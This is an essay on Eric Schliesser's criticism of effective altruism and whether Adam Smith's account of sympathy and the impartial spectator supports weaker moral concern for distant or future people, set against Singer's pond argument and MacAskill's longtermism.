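# Eric Schliesser, Adam Smith on sympathy and distance, and effective altruism's demand for impartial concern

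## Schliesser and the demand for impartial concern

Eric Schliesser is a philosopher at the University of Amsterdam who writes about Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century Scottish moral philosopher and economist, and is a persistent critic of parts of effective altruism. Effective altruism is a project and a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time. Its adherents ask for impartial concern, which gives equal weight to equal interests regardless of who has them, or where or when they live. Smith based his moral theory on sympathy, the fellow-feeling that arises when we imagine ourselves in another person's situation, and he knew that we feel less for people far away. A reader might guess that Schliesser objects, on Smith's behalf, that effective altruists demand more feeling for strangers than people have or owe.

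That guess doesn't fit his posts on effective altruism well. In them he argues mainly from institutions, political authority, conscience and uncertainty, and he approves of a good deal of what effective altruists do. He began *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) with the rule that he would leave aside the good effective altruists had done outside longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. He wrote that this work was "mostly wonderful stuff, and no cynicism about it is warranted." He repeated the rule two days later in the second post of the series.

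His approval has limits, though none of the following complaints is an objection to helping distant strangers. In *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) he wrote that he could "see no reason to criticize folks who give to or work at GiveWell", an organisation that recommends charities on evidence of how much good a donation does. He was willing to stipulate that GiveWell is a net benefit to the world, but wondered whether this was too charitable, because aid from afar predictably benefits the people who make careers in delivering it and can distort incentives and power where it arrives. He was more doubtful about the movement as a whole, because effective altruists had encouraged people to take lucrative jobs in order to donate, had turned towards the far future, and had committed themselves to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur whom a court had sentenced for fraud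 the week before.

### The Smith scholar and the blogger

Schliesser trained as a philosopher and now works as a political theorist among political scientists. His main work on Smith is the book *Adam Smith: Systematic Philosopher and Public Thinker* (2017). He told The Inequality Podcast in August 2025 that readers had debated for about 150 years whether *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith's book on moral psychology, and *The Wealth of Nations*, his book on political economy, contradicted each other. Schliesser assumed that the two books fit together and looked for the connection in Smith's account of the passions. On his reading, moral emotions are the same kind of thing as ordinary passions such as fear, except that our expectations of how other people will respond to what we feel are part of the feeling itself.

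The other half of the book is about Smith as the "public thinker" of its title. When Rhodes interviewed him for the magazine *Epoché* and asked what Smith thought intellectuals owe their society, Schliesser answered that for Smith a theory has to meet two tests, whether it is true and what happens if people take it as true and act on it. He calls this "responsible speech" and connects it with what philosophers of science call inductive risk. He returns to the idea in his criticism of longtermism, where he warns of the "political and inductive risks" of a programme that underestimates moral disagreement. This idea connects his reading of Smith to his criticism of effective altruists more plausibly than sympathy does, though he does not draw the connection himself. The connection is also complicated, because in the same interview he credits Smith with promoting the idea of "intellectual legislators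 of mankind", and one of his recurring complaints about longtermists is that they legislate for humanity without anyone's authority.

He also edited *Sympathy: A History* (2015), which traces the concept across philosophy and the sciences. Asked why sympathy keeps returning, he told Rhodes that people reach for it whenever they see some rapid joint action at a distance and cannot find the mechanism. Distance in that remark refers to an unexplained gap between things that act together, such as a magnet and a nail. It has no bearing on what we owe to people overseas, which is the sense of distance at issue in the debate about charity.

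Schliesser blogs at his own site, Digressions & Impressions, and at Crooked Timber, a group blog by academics, which carried his series on longtermism. The series mentions Smith in passing. In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), Schliesser complains that a history of the abolition of slavery omits Smith, who he thinks almost certainly influenced the abolitionist William Wilberforce. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), his example of a very bad fate, taken from Smith, is being framed and convicted for a murder one did not commit. Neither mention concerns sympathy or distance. Other writers have made the connection. The essay *Smith Meets Singer* compares Smith with Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work did most to inspire effective altruism, and von Negenborn (2024), in *Sentiments and Posterity*, applies Smith's moral sentiments to future generations.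 Schliesser does not turn his reading of Smith into an objection to impartial concern in these posts, so anyone who does is drawing their own inference.

### Singer's pond

The demand that such an objection would have to meet goes back to 1972. Lichtenberg, in *Absence and the Unfond Heart*, dates to that year the moment when contemporary philosophers began to ask hard questions about what affluent people owe the world's poor. Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher then lecturing at Oxford, had published "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", written while refugees from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, were dying for want of food, shelter and medicine. His argument is short:

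1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. By giving to relief agencies, well-off people can prevent such suffering and death without a sacrifice of that kind.

It follows that well-off people ought to give, and that keeping the money is wrong where most of us would call it merely ungenerous.

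The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which the pond example is meant to support. Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning in it. Wading in will ruin some clothes, but nobody thinks that is a reason to walk on. Singer also offered a weaker version of the premise, which requires us to act only when we would sacrifice nothing morally significant. Rescuing the child meets that condition too, and so does giving up much of our ordinary spending. The strong version demands much more. *Smith Meets Singer* explains that people would have to keep giving until another donation would cause them as much suffering as it relieved.

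Neither version mentions distance. Singer left it out deliberately, writing that it makes no moral difference whether he can help a neighbour's child ten yards off or "a Bengali whose name I shall never know, ten thousand miles away". He conceded that we may be more likely to help someone in front of us, but denied that this shows we *ought* to help that person rather than someone further away. He also conceded that people on the spot may be better judges of what is needed, which would be a practical reason to start close to home, but he thought that fast transport and trained observers in famine areas had largely removed it. On his view, distance makes no moral difference *in itself*, though it can matter as a sign of something else, such as ignorance or likely waste. He added that the existence of millions of other potential donors does not reduce what any one of them ought to do.

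Singer has kept this position, with some adjustment. In *Outsiders* (2004) he set out to defend his earlier view, "or at least something still recognizably related to it", while considering whether we owe more to compatriots than to foreigners. In a 2015 lecture at Oxford, *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, he used the pond to test whether our moral beliefs are consistent. Most of us believe it would be seriously wrong to let the child drown to save an expensive pair of shoes, but do not condemn people who fail to save a child in a poor country at a comparable cost. Singer thinks these beliefs clash, and he says he has explored several ways of reconciling them and none succeeds. He admits that the argument cannot force anyone to accept his conclusion, since a person could restore consistency by saying that it is fine to leave the child in the pond.

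Hardly anyone takes that option. The alternative is to find a difference between the two cases that justifies treating them differently, and some kind of distance is the obvious candidate. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books observed that most people accept the demand to rescue the drowning child but balk at the demand to save hundreds of distant ones, and asked whether any of us, Singer included, really believe his principle. The reviewer thought the answer depends on how morality is related to human motivation. Smith is worth bringing into the argument because he has a developed theory of that relation.

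### MacAskill and people not yet born

William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher at Oxford and one of the founders of effective altruism, extended the demand for impartial concern from distance in space to distance in time. His *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the subject of Schliesser's series, opens by asking readers to imagine living through every human life in turn, including all future lives. In a passage reproduced in Naked Capitalism's critical review, *What We Owe the Future* (2023), he explains that morality consists in large part of "putting ourselves in others' shoes" and treating their interests as we treat our own. Putting ourselves in others' shoes is close to sympathy in Smith's sense, but that imaginative exercise alone does not supply the requirement of equal treatment.

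The case for longtermism then rests on three premises: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and we can make their lives better. The first is a moral claim similar to Singer's. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, introduce it by extending a view we already tend to hold, that a person's welfare matters equally regardless of race, gender, class or place. They suggest that, arguably, it also matters equally whether the person lives now, in a hundred years or in a million.

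The second premise rests on estimates. A typical mammalian species lasts roughly a million years, which would leave humanity about 700,000 more, but the Earth could in principle support human life for at least another 500 million. Barrett and Schmidt report one of the more conservative estimates, an expected 10¹⁴ future people, or some 10,000 for every person now alive. The third premise is also factual but much harder to establish, because it requires that people today can foresee and steer effects over very long periods. Schliesser presses hardest on this premise and on the question of who authorised anyone to steer those effects.

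The numbers in the second premise make longtermism compatible with a good deal of partiality. MacAskill accepts that we may have stronger duties to our families and our contemporaries, because of special relationships and because we benefit from one another. He replies that future people still matter a good deal and that there are vastly more of them. If they outnumber the living by 10,000 to one, and each future person's interests count for only a hundredth of a living person's, the future still outweighs the present by a hundred to one, provided we could help both groups equally well. To overturn the conclusion by appeal to distance in time, a critic would therefore need either a very steep discount or a reason to reject adding up interests in this way. It would not be enough to show that people care less about the remote future, or even that it is permissible to care somewhat less.

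### What "impartiality" can mean

Writers on both sides use "impartiality" for at least three claims. The weakest is that no person's life or suffering matters less because of who that person is. The second is Singer's claim that distance gives us no reason to help someone less. The strongest is that one should bring about the most good overall, judged from no particular standpoint, giving no special weight to one's own life, family or country.

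A person can hold the first claim and reject the other two. Parents can consistently believe that a stranger's child is worth exactly as much as their own and still spend more on their own, because they think parenthood gives every parent a reason to do so. One can also accept Singer's claim about miles but reject the ambitious claim, by holding that a thousand miles of ocean is morally irrelevant but that a promise, a friendship or shared citizenship is relevant. "Moral distance" covers separation in space, time, acquaintance and institutions, and an argument about one of these may not apply to the others. Singer's own principle is demanding, but it requires us only to prevent bad things, not to produce as much good as possible.

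Much of the dispute about effective altruism conflates these claims. Under Schliesser's 2024 post, a commenter called Alex SL objected to being told to care exactly as much about an unknown person in Bangladesh as about his own daughter, and thought the demand incompatible with human nature. This is a fair objection to anyone who makes the most ambitious claim and means it as a rule about what people should feel. But it doesn't challenge the idea that people have equal worth, or show that the stranger in Bangladesh has a weaker claim on the commenter's spare money than an equally unknown stranger in the next town. Schliesser did not make this objection in his post. He was interested there in the distance created by borders and by "dramatic institutional and political differences" between donor and recipient.

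Smith uses "impartial" in yet another sense when he describes the impartial spectator, an imagined observer whose approval we use to judge feelings and conduct. This observer is impartial in the way a good judge is, informed and without a personal stake in the case. Effective altruism also calls for impartial concern, but the shared word leaves open whether such a judge would tell a mother to weigh her child's interests equally with everyone else's.

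*Against 'Effective Altruism'*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, ties the movement closely to the ambitious claim, through the consequentialist idea that our ability to produce value anywhere makes the same moral demands on us as our ability to produce it where we are. On this reading, the pond example belongs to a general theory, and refuting that theory would undermine much of effective altruism. The best-known form of the theory is utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being.

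Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford who is not a utilitarian, rejected this line of attack in "Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism" (2016). He argued that critics keep refuting utilitarianism and supposing that they have refuted effective altruism, when a person can accept effective altruism without being a utilitarian. A donor might believe that it is wrong to kill one person to save five, that promises bind even when breaking them would do more good, and that she may keep most of her income for her own projects and her children. A utilitarian would have to reject all three beliefs, at least in principle. But once she has decided to give away a tenth of her salary, none of them gives her a reason to choose a charity that saves one life over another that would save ten at the same price, since choosing the better charity harms nobody and breaks no promise. She can therefore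 be an effective altruist about that tenth and keep her ordinary moral beliefs.

It is unclear how far the commitment can be weakened before it becomes trivial. Berkey (2020), in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, points out that effective altruism is a social movement as well as a philosophy, so its members must decide which beliefs are essential partly by considering what helps build the movement. A shorter list admits more people but leaves philosophers less to dispute, since few would object in principle to giving money where it helps most. McMahan's donor still needs some impartiality to compare charities by the lives they save. At least within the tenth she has set aside, she must count a life saved in Malawi as much as one saved in Manchester. An appeal to Smith that showed only that she may favour her own children would not change where that money goes. For that, a critic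 would have to show that nearer strangers have a stronger claim than distant ones.

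## How sympathy and the impartial spectator work in Smith

Whether Smith can supply such an argument depends on his account of moral judgment in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. That account begins with how one person comes to approve of what another feels. Smith held that we try to share the feeling and approve of it if we succeed. Sympathy in his sense extends to every passion, including joy and anger, so sympathising with someone need not involve pitying them or wanting to help.

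### An angry neighbour

Suppose Helen comes home to find that her neighbour David has backed his van through her fence. He denies it, and she shouts at him in the street. Her friend Ruth comes round the corner and hears the shouting before she knows what it is about.

At this point Ruth is inclined to side against Helen. In his chapter *Of the Unsocial Passions*, Smith contrasts a cry of pain, which makes us run to help, with the voice of anger, which frightens or repels us until we know its cause. Ruth may put herself in David's place first, since he is the one facing the anger. So she asks what has happened. In *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity*, the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe (2023) quotes Smith's view that "What has befallen you?" is the first question we ask, and that our fellow-feeling is slight until we have an answer.

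Once Helen has explained, Ruth imagines being in her position. On Smith's account, Ruth's feeling comes more from picturing the situation than from catching Helen's mood, so it can differ from what Helen feels. It is less clear how much of her own character Ruth keeps when she imagines this. Early in the book, Smith writes as if Ruth imagines what she herself would feel about the fence. In the last part, he writes that when he condoles with a father who has lost his only son, he considers what he would suffer "if I was really you". Ben-Moshe calls these self-oriented and other-oriented sympathy. The difference matters if Ruth has no interest in fences and Helen built hers with her late father.

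Ruth will be less angry than Helen, however hard she tries to share Helen's anger. Smith thought that every sympathetic passion is weaker than the original, and that sympathy with anger is weakened further because the spectator also sympathizes with the person it is aimed at. Ruth is concerned for David too, and her fear of what Helen may do to him weakens her resentment of what he has done.

Ruth can now compare the anger Helen shows with the anger she can feel on Helen's behalf. If they roughly match, she regards Helen's anger as proper, which for Smith means that it fits its cause. Smith wrote that the right pitch lies "in a certain mediocrity", so anger can be too strong or too weak. If Helen screamed threats over a fence for an hour, that would be fury. But if she laughed and let David go on lying to her, Ruth might think her spiritless, because we despise a person who "tamely sits still"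 under an insult. Smith also noticed that, as long as an injured person doesn't seem spiritless, the more patience she shows, the angrier we usually become with whoever injured her.

Meanwhile Helen sees from Ruth's face that she has gone too far. She wants Ruth on her side, since it pleases us when others share our feelings and hurts us when they don't. So she imagines how the scene looks to someone whose own fence is intact, and this calms her. Smith compared this to music, writing that the angry person must "flatten" the "sharpness" of the passion's "natural tone" until others can go along with it. Ruth adjusts too, by taking in details she had missed. Their feelings end up close enough for Ruth to agree that Helen should demand the cost of the fence and tell David plainly why.

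### From judging others to judging oneself

Helen could also do this alone, later that night, because she has learned to look at herself as Ruth would. Smith thought we judge other people before we judge ourselves. Someone who grew up without human company could no more think about the propriety of his feelings than about the beauty of his face, because he would lack the mirror that other people's expressions provide. When we find that others judge us as freely as we judge them, we begin to wonder how we look to them, and each of us divides "into two persons", a judge and an agent. As judge, Helen tries to sympathise with the Helen who shouted, and approves of her feelings as far as she can share them.

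Smith distinguished the love of praise from the love of praiseworthiness. We want approval, but we also want to deserve it, so Helen aims at more than pleasing the neighbours. A liar who wins admiration for adventures he never had can enjoy it only by not thinking about what his listeners would feel if they knew. Suppose Helen's friends, who are fond of her, all tell her that she was magnificent. They don't know that the fence stood on David's land and that she had promised months ago to move it. The impartial spectator knows what Helen knows and has no stake in the quarrel, so he would not praise her. Smith also calls him "the man within", and describes turning from the verdict of actual spectators to his as an appeal to a higher court.

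Helen may still find it hard to hold out against the people around her. Smith wrote that when everyone condemns us, the spectator within gives his opinion in our favour "with fear and hesitation". His example is Calas, whom a court in Toulouse executed for murdering his own son. Calas knew he was innocent, yet with his last breath he seemed to mind the disgrace more than the cruelty of the punishment. Smith thought only religion could comfort a person in that position. This kind of conscience can correct the society it developed in, but few people can do entirely without that society's agreement.

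### What the spectator is impartial between

The spectator is impartial because of the position he judges from, which Smith explains by analogy with eyesight. The mountains outside Smith's window look smaller than the room he is sitting in, and he can compare their sizes only by imagining a place about equally far from both. In the same way, a small loss of our own looks larger to us than a stranger's ruin. To compare our loss with the stranger's, we must view them from the position of "a third person, who has no particular connexion with either".

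This third person asks whether he can go along with each party's motives, and he shares the resentment of anyone who suffers an injury. He doesn't simply approve of whatever produces the most total welfare. Smith gives the example of a poor man who could steal from a rich one. He condemns the theft, even though he grants that the money might help the poor man much more than its loss would hurt the rich one. A utilitarian who considered only those two men would have to approve of it. She could reply that theft makes everyone less secure, and Smith agrees that the peace of society depends on rules against it. But he also thinks that the thief wrongs his victim by treating himself as the better man, and this would be true even if nobody else were affected.

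Smith does give some weight to numbers. Just before the example of the theft, he wrote that when other people's happiness depends on our conduct, we dare not "prefer the interest of one to that of many". He had in mind people such as the soldier who would be ashamed to hesitate when the service required him to risk his life. The "one" in this passage is oneself. Here, as in his well-known discussion of an earthquake in China, Smith is correcting a person's preference for himself over others. Deriving a rule for choosing between one stranger and ten, or between a stranger nearby and a stranger abroad, requires a further argument.

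### Schliesser on sympathy and causes

Schliesser (2014), in *Counterfactual Causal Reasoning in Smithian Sympathy*, argues that all but the simplest sympathetic judgments "crucially depend on counterfactual causal reasoning", or working out what would happen if things were different. For Ruth to sympathize with Helen's anger, she has to find out what caused it and work out what the same cause would make her feel in Helen's place. Helen has to work out what she would feel as a bystander. Smith is usually read as describing how people's feelings adjust to one another. In a 2012 draft of the paper, Schliesser accepts that the sympathetic process ends in a feeling, and suggests that people go through it so quickly and habitually that they are hardly aware of it.

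Schliesser's best evidence is Smith's remark that even our sympathy with grief or joy is "extremely imperfect" until we know the cause. He also cites cases in which the spectator sympathises with a feeling the other person doesn't have. For example, Smith allows that we can sympathise with the gratitude of someone who isn't grateful, provided his feeling would match ours if he were. These cases favour Schliesser's reading, because a spectator can't catch a feeling from someone who doesn't have it.

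Schliesser treats propriety as a judgment of proportion. In the draft, he explains that we compare the cause, the feeling it produces, the resulting action and the effects the agent could foresee. Merit, or whether someone deserves reward or punishment, also depends on the actual effects. He contrasts Smith with his friend David Hume, who held that an effect is always in proportion to its cause. Smith thought that in moral life the two can be wildly out of proportion, as when a broken fence leads to threats of murder. Ben-Moshe, in his *Review of Eric Schliesser's Adam Smith*, confirms that the 2017 book makes the same claims about counterfactual reasoning and proportionality.

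The draft has a serious gap because it does not explain what makes a feeling proportionate. If anger is proportionate only when an impartial spectator could share it, then describing the judgment in terms of causes does not identify the standard used to make it. Schliesser also concedes that Smith gives no evidence that ordinary people experience their moral lives in causal terms.

On Schliesser's reading, sympathy requires knowledge of causes. This implies, though he doesn't say so in the draft, that we may fail to sympathise with people far away both because our feelings for them are faint and because we don't know what has happened to them. Better information would remove the second obstacle. This is close to Singer's view that distance can matter as a sign of ignorance without mattering in itself.

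### Feelings and institutions

According to Ben-Moshe, Schliesser distinguishes natural sentiments from moral ones, which people cultivate. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Adam Smith* (2017) reproduces from the book, Schliesser calls the content of a social passion "inherently normative". He explained on The Inequality Podcast that, for Smith, well-socialised people don't think about norms because they have absorbed them as feelings. Helen doesn't need to consult a rule to feel embarrassed about shouting in the street. Feelings also influence institutions. Schliesser told Rhodes that Smith explains long-run developments such as the division of labour by stable human propensities, whose results nobody could have foreseen at the start.

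A society can also train people's feelings badly. On the podcast Schliesser said that, in Smith's view, great wealth corrupts moral judgment, because we admire the rich too readily and are too harsh on the poor. People can use the impartial spectator to correct their own judgment, and Schliesser thinks Smith also wanted a standard of impartiality to govern public policy. An adviser who applied it should "put their thumb on the scale in favor of the poor", since the government already listens to the rich. He admits that this interpretation is somewhat controversial. Favoring the poor is easier to defend as impartial if it only offsets the influence the rich already have, much as a judge might take extra care to hear a party who can't afford a lawyer.

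Ben-Moshe also reports the book's claim that Smith is a consequentialist about social institutions, meaning that he evaluates them by their results. On this reading, Smith can condemn a theft that does more good than harm and still judge a tax by the good it does. So a critic of effective altruism who relies on Schliesser's reading of Smith can't object to judging by results as such.

One of Ben-Moshe's doubts about the book concerns the source of the spectator's standard. Schliesser argues that Smith was not an empiricist and relied on innate ideas, based partly on a passage about the idea of "exact propriety and perfection" in everyone's mind. Ben-Moshe points out that in the same passage Smith says people form this idea gradually, from observation. Ben-Moshe seems to be right, and Smith's remarks about the mirror support him. But Smith did believe that nature gives us "an original desire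 to please", so Schliesser could still claim that some of our dispositions are innate, even if our idea of propriety is not.

### Ben-Moshe and reasons that bind nearly everyone

Schliesser is mainly explaining how Smith thought moral judgment works, and on The Inequality Podcast he described the spectator as telling us what moral standards ought to be "locally or nationally". Ben-Moshe uses the spectator more ambitiously in his 2023 paper, to defend a version of the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard's claim that valuing humanity in oneself commits one to valuing it in others. Seen from the spectator's standpoint, I am "but one of the multitude", so my perspective has no better claim to recognition than yours. That alone would let each of us concede that the other's perspective matters to the other, and still ignore it. But the spectator also humbles my self-love, and to sympathize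 without self-love I have to imagine being you. So I ought to consider your situation from your perspective too. Ben-Moshe accepts that this applies even to people with monstrous views, whom I must try to understand but need not agree with.

He then argues that reasons which hold from this standpoint override private ones. Whether I read a novel or watch a film depends on what I like, but helping someone in immediate, life-threatening danger takes precedence over both, regardless of my tastes. Singer's drowning child would presumably qualify, but the example doesn't settle whether a starving child ten thousand miles away would.

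Ben-Moshe has since developed the account in a book, which he described before publication in an interview with Cheng (2026), *Nir Ben-Moshe's new book draws on Adam Smith to explore morality*. He said there that the spectator gives reasons to "nearly all people", because most of us want to be worthy of approval. He also distinguished a spectator who applies a society's standards fairly from a universal one who can judge the standards themselves. The first might have accepted many of the standards of 1930s Germany, but the second would have ruled out those that permitted discrimination.

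It is uncertain how reliably people reach the universal standpoint, since each of us first constructs a spectator from the people we have met. Ben-Moshe expects progress to be gradual, as members of a dominant group learn about the people they look down on, consider their interests and come to see them as equals. Smith himself did not fully reach this standpoint. He criticised slavery, but according to Ben-Moshe, Schliesser's book shows that Smith's proposed constitution for an Atlantic empire was biased against its non-white subjects.

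If Ben-Moshe's argument succeeds, it supports the weakest form of impartiality, that nobody matters less because of who they are. It also requires us to consider the perspectives of everyone concerned, including people overseas. It leaves open whether Helen may take distance into account when she donates money.

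## Whether concern may weaken with distance

Suppose Helen has a hundred pounds to give after two floods, one in the next county and one in Bangladesh, and knows nobody in either place. Smith never discusses a choice between two groups of strangers, but he writes about distance several times in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, and a critic of impartial concern could use some of those passages.

### The earthquake and the little finger

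Smith imagines that an earthquake swallows all of China, and asks how "a man of humanity in Europe" with no connection to the place would take the news. He would express his sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, and perhaps speculate about the effect on European trade. Then he would go back to his business or his pleasure as if nothing had happened. If he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, he would not sleep tonight, but he would snore soundly over the ruin of a hundred million people, provided he never saw them.

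Smith then asks whether this man would sacrifice the hundred million to save his finger, and answers that human nature "startles with horror at the thought". If the strength of our feelings determined what we do, the man would make the trade, since he minds more about the finger. Smith concludes that "reason, principle, conscience" restrain him, together with a love of what is honourable in our own character. He doesn't think benevolence does, and calls it a "feeble spark".

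The passage therefore supports both sides. Smith grants that a decent person feels little for people far away, but he denies that such a person may treat their lives as worth little when he acts. How close this comes to Singer's view depends on what "sacrifice" means. Smith says that conscience shows us "the propriety of generosity and the deformity of injustice", and he counts giving up our own greatest interests for the still greater interests of others as generosity. That goes well beyond not harming people. But calling generosity proper does not imply that a person who keeps his money does wrong, which is what Singer says.

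### Grief for people we cannot help

A few paragraphs later Smith attacks the "whining and melancholy moralists" who reproach us for being happy while so many people are in misery. He thinks their demand is absurd, because for every person in pain there are twenty who are doing well or tolerably, and we have no more reason to weep with the one than to rejoice with the twenty. He also thinks nobody can meet the demand, and that people who pretend to meet it only make themselves look gloomy. Finally, he thinks such grief would be useless even if we could feel it, since it would make us miserable without helping anyone, and he compares it to troubling ourselves about "the world in the moon."

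The argument from numbers is a weak one against giving, because a sick person needs a doctor just as much when twenty others are healthy. The argument from uselessness is better, but Smith applies it only to people "whom we can neither serve nor hurt". Even about them he is less comfortable than his mockery suggests, since just before it he writes that our natural indifference to them and our anxiety about ourselves are "perhaps, equally improper".

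Smith is also criticizing melancholy about distant suffering. An effective altruist could agree with him entirely and still set up a monthly donation, because giving doesn't require melancholy.

### The order of care

Smith treats this question most fully in Part VI, which he added to the 1790 edition. He asks there in what order nature recommends people to our care. Each person cares first for himself, then for the people he lives with, and among them for his children before his parents. More distant relations follow, and Smith also includes colleagues, neighbours, friends whose character we admire, and people who have been kind to us. After all of these, he places people whose extraordinary fortune, good or bad, draws our attention, including the poor and wretched.

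Lack of acquaintance is the kind of distance that matters most in this list. Smith calls affection "nothing but habitual sympathy", which people acquire by living together. A father separated from his infant son tends to feel less for him when he returns as a man, and Smith jokes that the mysterious "force of blood" exists only in tragedies and romances. Institutions also affect the order. In the Scottish Highlands, where families had to defend one another, a chieftain treated the poorest man of his clan as a cousin. In commercial countries, where the law protects everyone, relatives drift apart and forget within a few generations that they are related.

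In Smith's order, nature recommends people to our care according to how much they need our help and how much good we can do them. He applies the same principle to countries. He reckons that France may have nearly three times as many inhabitants as Britain, so its prosperity should matter much more from the standpoint of mankind. But nobody, he says, would think a British subject a good citizen if he always preferred France for that reason. He explains this by saying that mankind does best if each person attends mainly to the part of it within "his abilities and … his understanding".

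Smith ends with universal benevolence. He writes that our good-will "is circumscribed by no boundary", but that we can very seldom give effective help beyond our own country. He holds that the care of universal happiness is God's business, and that human beings have "a much humbler department", the care of their own happiness and that of their family, friends and country. He recalls the charge that Marcus Aurelius neglected the prosperity of Rome while contemplating that of the universe.

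This division of labour relies on Smith's belief in providence. If God looks after the whole, nobody loses when each of us looks after a small part. Without that belief, it is unclear who looks after people whose own neighbours and government are too poor to help them. Smith calls the suspicion of "a fatherless world" the most melancholy of all reflections, but he doesn't say how the division of labour would change in such a world.

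### A Smithian argument against equal concern

These passages suggest an argument that a critic of effective altruism might make. It is a reconstruction from Smith's text, and Schliesser does not make it in his posts on effective altruism.

1. We sympathise less with people the less we have to do with them.
2. An informed and disinterested spectator can share this unequal concern, and would disapprove of someone who lacked it.
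3. We usually understand people near us better, and can help them more effectively.
4. So the spectator approves when we do more for people near us, and morality does not require equal concern.

The first premise is broadly true as psychology, but the kind of distance matters. In *Emotions for Future People*, Sacco and Andina (2023) argue that we feel little for future generations mainly because we respond more to identified victims and empathise less with people unlike ourselves, not because we discount the future, as is commonly thought. If they are right, a good reporter could do a lot to shorten the distance between Helen and a family in Bangladesh, but no reporter can do the same for people who will live in the year 3000.

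Smith's best evidence for the second premise concerns families. He writes that a man who felt no more for the death of his own son than for that of another man's son would seem a bad father. This explains why Helen may put her children first, but it doesn't help her with the floods, because she has no children in either. Smith does allow that we owe neighbours "certain small good offices" more than we owe them to other people, and his remarks about patriotism would give her some reason to favour her own country. But he criticises a citizen who prefers France "upon all occasions", and that criticism doesn't apply to someone who makes a single gift to Bangladesh after a flood.

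Inferring what the spectator approves from what we feel faces a more general difficulty. Smith introduced the spectator to correct "the otherwise natural inequality of our sentiments", so the naturalness of an inequality does not show that the spectator would leave it uncorrected. If the spectator's standpoint settles how much some of our reasons weigh, as Ben-Moshe argues, Helen cannot learn how much the flood in Bangladesh matters from how little it upsets her. She needs to know whether someone with no stake in either place would endorse the difference in her concern. The spectator would clearly endorse her greater concern for her own children, but apart from what he says about usefulness, Smith gives no comparable argument for favouring strangers in the next county over those farther away.

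### De Grouchy on widening sympathy

Sophie de Grouchy, a French philosopher, thought that Smith had stopped too early, because he had described sympathy and its effects but not its cause. In *Letters on Sympathy*, which she published in 1798 as an appendix to her translation of his book, she set out to find that cause. Sandrine Bergès explains in *Empathy in Sophie de Grouchy (1764–1822)* that de Grouchy looked for it in the body, beginning with the relationship between a baby and its nurse. Bergès also translated the letters into English, and she and Schliesser edited them as *Sophie de Grouchy's Letters on Sympathy* (2019).

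According to de Grouchy, a physical pain has two parts. One is local, such as the pain in a broken arm. The other is a general distress that affects all our organs and can outlast the local pain. Remembering an old injury revives the general distress, and so does seeing someone else's injury. Once we have an abstract idea of pain, she claims, that idea alone can revive the distress. So on her account, we can sympathize with someone who isn't in front of us.

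De Grouchy agreed that sympathy soon fades on its own. It lasts longer if we reflect on the suffering we briefly saw and remember that we could suffer in the same way. But reflection takes time, which people who must work constantly to stay alive rarely have, while the rich are shielded from even the idea of misery. She concluded that laws should aim at equality of wealth among citizens, partly so that everyone has the leisure to become humane. Her evidence is mostly anecdotal, and her remarks about peasants are condescending. Still, if she is even partly right, the unequal sympathy in the first premise depends on upbringing and law as well as on nature, and a society could reduce that inequality.

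De Grouchy also noticed that the people who help most may feel least. A surgeon can cut into a screaming patient because he thinks of him as someone to be saved, and this thought comes before the painful impressions. The same may be true of a donor who reads cost tables without crying. De Grouchy did not argue that we owe everyone equal concern, but her example is a good reply to the view that helping distant people well requires feeling for them as we feel for our friends.

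### What nearness teaches

The third premise of the reconstructed argument is that we know more about people near us and can do more for them. The political theorist Fonna Forman has pointed out a complication in the claim about knowledge. Smith's ideal judge is both well-informed and impartial. Our friends know the details of our lives but judge us too gently because they are fond of us, while strangers lack both the knowledge and the fondness. Forman calls the ideal "essentially Janus-faced", since the judge must be close and distant at once.

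Sivertsen (2019), in *On the Practical Impossibility of Being Both Well-Informed and Impartial*, argues that we can't avoid bias by learning everything about a person we have never met through imagination, because imagining someone's situation in detail makes that person feel close and brings the bias back. In one experiment he describes, Gino and Galinsky asked participants to take the perspective of a person who had selfishly kept a reward that could have been split. The participants then judged the selfishness less harshly and became more inclined to act selfishly themselves. Other findings are mixed, with some studies reporting that people judge wrongs more severely when they imagine them as remote and others reporting the opposite.

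These experiments are about judging conduct, so they bear only indirectly on Helen's question of how much to help. But Sivertsen ends with a case about money. An informant told a researcher studying the foreign travels of German members of parliament that "ignorance protects from granting", because it is much harder to refuse a project funding after visiting it and meeting the people who run it. If Helen visited the next county, she would learn what the flood victims need, but she would probably also become less able to compare them fairly with anyone else. Local knowledge is therefore a good reason to consult local people, but a weaker reason to let them decide between their own town and another.

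### Help that travels

Smith's claim that good-will towards China or Japan could rarely "be exerted with much effect" was a factual one about his own time, and it no longer holds for many living strangers. If a charity can cheaply and reliably prevent deaths abroad, we can now serve the people it reaches. Smith's own principle that beneficence should go where it is necessary and useful then begins to favour them, because a hundred pounds usually does more for someone who has almost nothing. This reply depends on the aid working, which Schliesser's doubts about institutions call into question.

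It is less convincing for people who do not exist yet. Riedener (2025), in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, compares them with the people a donor to Oxfam might help. The donor doesn't know exactly whom she will help or how, but she knows roughly what makes their lives go well, because they value friendships and achievements much as she does. She has no such knowledge of people a million years from now, and any influence she has on them is extremely indirect.

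Smith's "neither serve nor hurt" doesn't quite describe future people either, since we can hurt some of them, for instance by burying radioactive waste carelessly. Smith also praised the statesman whose institutions secure the happiness of his fellow-citizens "for many succeeding generations", so he didn't think that beneficence ends with the living. In discussing prudence, he says that the impartial spectator sees a person's present and future situations "nearly at the same distance", and so applauds someone who saves for old age. That remark concerns a single life, and applying it to different people in different centuries is an inference. But it suggests that a follower of Smith who defends weaker concern for future people should appeal to our limited knowledge and power, not to when those people will live.

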